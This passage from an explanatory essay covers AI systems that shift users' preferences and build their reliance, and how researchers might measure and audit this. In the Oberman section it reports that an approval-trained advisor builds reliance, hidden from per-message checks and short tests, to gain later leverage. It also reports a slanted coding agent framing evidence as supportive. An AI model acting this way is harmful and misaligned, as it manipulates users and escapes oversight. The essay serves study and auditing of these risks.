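All of this concerns a single task, but people's preferences change over the years anyway. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which older adults increasingly put emotional stability and close relationships first. An assistant would serve Ana badly at sixty if it still held her to what she wanted at twenty.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a model on users' past behaviour to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They compared this with the "natural shift", or how preferences would change without the recommender's interference. A designer can treat changes close to the natural shift as safe and penalize a system that causes changes further from it. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still kept users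 engaged.

Suppose Ana's interest in the sea, on a scale of 0 to 10, would drop from 9 to 8 over five years without the assistant, because she gets busier. With the assistant, it drops to 4. The assistant caused 4 of the 5 points of decline. If the designer allows a departure of up to 2 points from the natural shift, the assistant fails.

However, "natural" means only "without this system". If the hotel company still pays for the newspaper, the newspaper's articles are part of Ana's natural shift. The prediction also depends on data from people who may have been using other recommenders for years. And a departure from the natural shift can be good for someone. If the assistant told Ana that the water was clean and she swam more as a result, it would be penalized just like an assistant that discouraged her from swimming.

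According to Kanwal and Tran, a later paper by Carroll and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a system is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Swimming lessons for a frightened child would fail this standard because they are worse than no lessons by her present preferences, even though they are much better by her later ones. Inaction always passes, so Kanwal and Tran expect the standard to favor inaction much of the time.

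Dropping it means deciding whether Ana's current or later preferences count. Carroll and colleagues found that existing training methods already made this choice implicitly. Methods that learn from people's demonstrations favour their early preferences. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers favours their preferences after the interaction, when the model has had a chance to influence them.

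### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences, and their own proposal, constructive alignment, is meant to limit how. They describe a person by her beliefs and her preferences, both of which change over time. They also separate what the AI system does from how its designers arrange the interaction. The first distinction separates a corrected belief about the beach from a new dislike of it, and the second helps to show which changes result from the designers' decisions.

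Preferences in turn have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. One of the proposed limits, inner coherence, restricts the conflict between these layers. If D is the amount of conflict at each moment, the total over time must stay below a tolerance ε:

D₀ + D₁ + D₂ + … ≤ ε

(The full version can give less weight to conflict that lies further in the future.)

This would stop an assistant that feeds Ana's taste for comfort while she still thinks of herself as a sea swimmer. But it has an awkward consequence for people whose wants and values already fit an unjust life. Imagine a woman who defers to her husband and feels little conflict about it, say 0.1 a year, or 0.5 over five years. If an assistant introduces her to a women's group like those in Andhra Pradesh, she may feel a conflict of 0.6 in each of the first two years before returning to 0.1, for a five-year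 total of 1.5. With a tolerance of 1, the assistant is allowed to leave her as she is but not to introduce her to the group.

A second limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when she judges what happened by her final preferences. This limit runs into the same regress. Suppose that before she had the assistant, Ana would have rated her dissatisfaction with a life without the sea at 8 out of 10. After five years with the assistant, she rates it at 1. If the limit allows ratings up to 2, the assistant passes because it changed the preferences on which Ana bases her rating.

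Kanwal and Tran want to combine this limit with others, including limits on manipulation and on how far a system can shift someone's preferences. Together, they would catch more cases than any single limit. But someone has to set each tolerance, and a system would have to infer people's beliefs and preferences from what they say and do. Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and a starting point, and there is no evidence yet on how well it works with real users.

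### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models something easier to observe, which is how often a person does what an assistant advises. This share, ε (unrelated to the tolerance above), grows as messages build reliance and shrinks with disuse:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If Ana starts by following 10% of the assistant's advice, with η at 0.2 and δ at 0.05, the next value is

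0.95 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.275.

After that it rises to about 0.41 and 0.50, and eventually levels off at η / (η + δ) = 0.8.

The assistant can build Ana's reliance on it without steering her. It could spend a year sending charming messages that recommend the beach, where she was going anyway. Someone who checked each message for a push towards the pool would find nothing, even though the assistant was gaining the ability to push her later. Short tests can miss this too. In one of Oberman's examples, an advisor trained to win approval does best by simply answering if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but by building reliance if it lasts sixteen.

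Oberman proves that an external limit on how much a person's behaviour can follow an assistant's advice also limits what the person can lose from then on. Erasing the assistant's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure recovers what the person has already lost. Oberman measures a person's power by what she could still secure whatever the assistant said, and links this to Pettit's view that unused power can still dominate.

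The model covers only dependence, though, and Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. If Ana stopped using the assistant but no longer cared for the sea, her ε would fall to zero and the model would treat her as independent again. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans. And people who stop making their own decisions get worse at making them, but the model compares Ana indefinitely with a version of herself who never had an assistant and kept all her skills.

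### Audits when everyone has been exposed

If almost everyone in Saltmere uses the same assistant, researchers can no longer reliably compare users with non-users, because the few who refuse it will differ from the rest, as the analysts who worked alone did. Taking it away from a randomly chosen half of the town would show the effect of losing it, but those residents would keep any tastes and habits they had already formed.

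Older records can sometimes replace the missing group. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares the work of two coding agents with that of many teams of human analysts who tested the same hypothesis in an earlier study. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a considerably wider one. Both reached conclusions broadly in line with the human ones. The comparison was possible only because the earlier study had recorded how people did the work by themselves.

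Researchers don't need an unexposed group if they randomize the assistant's slant. A company could give one version of an assistant to half its users and a version with the opposite slant to the rest, as the coin-flip trial did on a small scale. Everyday effects are probably much smaller than those in the trial, so the groups would have to be large. For a choice that normally splits evenly, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, and about 40,000 for a difference of 1 point. Few organizations other than the AI companies have access to that many users.

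This design measures only the effects of differences between the versions. If both describe the beach as a business asset and never as a place to swim, the comparison won't show the effect of that description, just as the study of Chinese textbooks couldn't detect the effects of lessons that the old and new books shared.

Researchers can also slant an agent and examine its output without involving any users. This is cheaper, but the result can depend on which output they examine. When *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* tested an instruction to select findings that supported a hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions almost always presented the evidence as supportive. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, by contrast, found that agents with assigned beliefs chose analyses to fit those beliefs. The two experiments used different tasks and instructions,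 so an audit should check both the numbers and the text.

Comparing models from different companies can reveal a slant that only one of them has. Hewitt and colleagues compared how six chatbots affected users' opinions on each of 12 topics. The chatbots' effects differed significantly on only one topic, American emissions targets (p = 0.01). If the chatbots had identical effects and the topics were independent, a result at least that strong would still appear in at least one of the 12 topics about 11% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²). After correcting for the number of topics tested, they found no significant differences. This is reassuring about the risk that one company favours its own politics, but it is little evidence against a slant that all six chatbots share. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which the political biases of different models were highly correlated.

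Researchers could also turn Williams's question into an experiment by telling analysts about the coin flip, showing them the best case for the other option, and letting them choose again. If agreement with the agent then dropped from 86% to 80%, 30 of the 36 matches that its advocacy had added would remain.

Those 30 might reflect real persuasion, or they might reflect the effect of having made a choice. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their first preference was weak. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need a second group who read the same arguments but learned about the coin flip before making any choice. If this group sided with the agent much less often, the act of choosing, rather than the arguments, would explain much of why the analysts kept their first answer. Both groups should also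 hear the other side from a source the agent did not help write, because otherwise they may judge the agent's advice by standards it gave them.
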